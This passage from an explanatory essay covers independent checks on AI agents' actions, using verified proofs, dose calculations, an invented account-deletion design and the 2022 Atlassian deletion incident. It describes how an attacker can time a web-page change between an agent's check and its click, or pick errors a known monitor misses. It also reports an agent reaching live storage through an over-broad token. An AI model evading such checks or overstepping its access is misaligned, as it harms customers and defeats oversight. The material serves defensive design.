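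On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the AI model Claude. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Two checkers written independently of Lean's kernel also accepted the whole proof, one in 3 minutes 15 seconds and the other in 27 minutes 42 seconds, on computers running dozens of processes at once (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

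These checks meet most of the requirements for an independent dose calculation. Different people wrote the checkers, in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The checkers also worked from an inert export of the proof they were checking, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

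Older versions of two checkers couldn't process one construction in the proof, so they returned "declined" instead of accepting or rejecting it. A program that checks an agent's actions needs the same third answer, because otherwise a command it can't interpret might count as safe.

None of these programs can check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

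In a formal proof, a true statement that isn't what the reader expects is more dangerous than a false one, because nobody could prove the false statement and the mistake would come to light. OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 mathematics papers in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For one paper on a problem open since 1960, the code proves a corollary instead. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume that the main result was proved.

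The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement takes two lines, and experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that the proof ended in exactly that statement, so people had to read two lines instead of 17 million. A recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, requires much more reading because its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the "sporadic" groups.

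An agent's user can get the same benefit if they can state the request as a short, exact condition that a person can read and a program can test. The agent's work can then be as long and complicated as necessary. A wrong condition is still an input error, and the checker will enforce it as written. For the reply to the customer, a program can confirm the recipient and the amount of any refund, but a person has to judge the tone.

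### When someone designs the error

The overdoses in Panama, Épinal, Glasgow and New York all began with honest mistakes. Agents also read web pages and emails written by people who may want them to do harm. Jiang and colleagues describe an attacker who controls a website and times a small change to the page for the moment between the agent's check and its click. The page works normally for human visitors, and the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the agent.

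Deliberate attacks change how the miss rates of combined checks are calculated. In the earlier invented example, check A misses 5% of easy errors and 75% of hard ones, and check B has the reverse rates. Accidental errors are equally likely to be easy or hard, but an attacker who knows check A will choose a hard error every time.

| Checks | Accidental errors missed | Deliberate attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|
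| A alone | 40% | 75% |
| Two checks like A | 28% | 56% |
| A and B | 4% | 4% |

Against an attacker, repeating the same check helps much less than its average results suggest, while adding a different kind of check helps a great deal. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 3.75% chance of getting past both A and B, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 53%. An alarm should therefore trigger a search for the source of the attack as well as block the action.

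The best reply to this objection is to keep the attacker's text away from the checker, as Claude Code does by withholding web pages from its classifier. Persuasive text also has no effect on a fixed program, as long as the attacker can't change the data the program relies on. Medical detection rates are a poor guide to how often a checker would catch an attack, because nobody designed the medical errors to pass.

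### Whether the checker can stop the act

Software between an agent and its tools can block an unapproved action, much as the Utah clinic's information system blocks an unapproved plan, if the agent has no other way to reach those tools. At PocketOS, an agent working in a test environment was able to reach live storage because its access token had broad permissions. A checking program can stop such a call only if the agent can't use its tokens without going through the program.

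Stopping late is also less useful for many agent actions. Staff who notice an error after one radiotherapy session can still correct the remaining sessions, whereas a single agent command can do all its harm at once. Dividing a large action into batches gives people a similar chance to stop partway through.

### Deleting inactive accounts

The following design is invented. A company has 119,200 customer accounts, and a manager asks an agent to delete those with no sign-in since 1 December 2024. The agent prepares this command:

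`DELETE FROM accounts WHERE last_login > '2024-12-01'`

The agent has reversed the comparison, so the command would delete the customers who have signed in since that date. The command is valid, and a tired reviewer might well approve it.

Before anyone sees the command, a second model writes a query from the manager's original message. The model works in a fresh context and can read the database but not change it. Its query returns 1,200 accounts. Software then runs the condition from the agent's command on the same snapshot of the database, without deleting anything, and finds 118,000 accounts.

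The action level can be strict because both lists come from the same data, unlike two dose calculations that model the body differently. If the agent's list contains even one account that the check's list does not, the deletion stops. If the agent's list omits up to 1% of the accounts (12 accounts), the software records the difference and continues, because the company can delete a missed account later. Comparing the accounts themselves is safer than comparing totals, because if half of the customers had been inactive, the reversed command would have matched about the right number of accounts even though every one was wrong.

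Here the lists have nothing in common, so the software sends the case to a person. The reviewer sees the manager's request, both conditions, both totals and a few accounts from each list. With the two conditions side by side, the reversed sign is easy to find. The reviewer can't edit the check just to make it agree, as seems to have happened in Edinburgh, and any correction goes back through the comparison. Reviewers see only the cases where the lists disagree, so they have few to review.

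The agent corrects its command, and the lists now match. The software locks the approved version by storing its exact text and the 1,200 account numbers. If someone later edits the command or a script it calls, the stored version no longer matches and the deletion can't run.

The deletion is due to run overnight, and three of the 1,200 customers sign in that evening. The lock can't detect this, because the command hasn't changed. So at the moment of deletion, the database tests each account again and deletes it only if it is on the approved list and still inactive, which means the three accounts are kept. The test and the deletion are a single operation, so no customer can sign in between them.

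The software first deletes 20 accounts, drawn at random from the approved list, and waits a day. If deleting an account also deletes its old invoices, which the accounts department has to keep, neither query would reveal this, because both only select customers. An automatic count after the first batch would show that the invoice table had shrunk, and the software would stop with 20 customers' invoices to restore from a backup instead of about 1,200.

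An error in the source data can pass every step. Suppose the `last_login` column doesn't record sign-ins through the company's mobile app, and 90 of the 1,200 customers use only the app. Both queries rely on that column, so they return the same wrong list. The lock preserves that list, and the test at the moment of deletion misses the error because it uses the same incomplete data. The reviewer never sees the case because the two queries didn't disagree.

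The first batch probably won't expose it. A random batch of 20 has about a 79% chance of including at least one of the 90 customers, but if each of them opens the app on one day in ten, the chance that any affected customer notices during the day's wait is about 14%.

To catch this error before the deletion, someone has to know that the column is incomplete, or compare it with the app's records. The company can still limit the damage by hiding deleted accounts for 30 days before erasing them. About nine of the 90 customers would find their accounts missing on the first day after the full deletion, and staff could then restore all 90.

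### A real deletion that passed its checks

The software company Atlassian had several of these safeguards in April 2022, when its engineers set out to delete an old app from customers' sites. No AI agent was involved. Atlassian (2022) explains that the team requesting the deletion supplied the IDs of whole sites instead of the IDs of the app. The deletion system accepted either kind of ID without warning.

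Colleagues who reviewed the script checked which function it called and how, but not the numbers. A test in a separate environment couldn't reveal the error because the numbers didn't exist there. Engineers first ran the script on 30 live sites, and it worked because those 30 numbers dated from before the mix-up. The next run deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. A customer reported a problem 8 minutes into the run, but staff didn't connect the report with the script until 52 minutes after the run had finished. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

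A separate list made from the original request would have contained apps, while the script's list contained sites, so even a simple comparison could have stopped the run. The small first batch didn't reveal the error because it came from a different list than the rest. Atlassian decided to require "soft deletes", which staff can reverse, before any permanent deletion of customer data. By that November, Atlassian had also reduced the number of services that could delete sites and was preparing to add a delay before each deletion.
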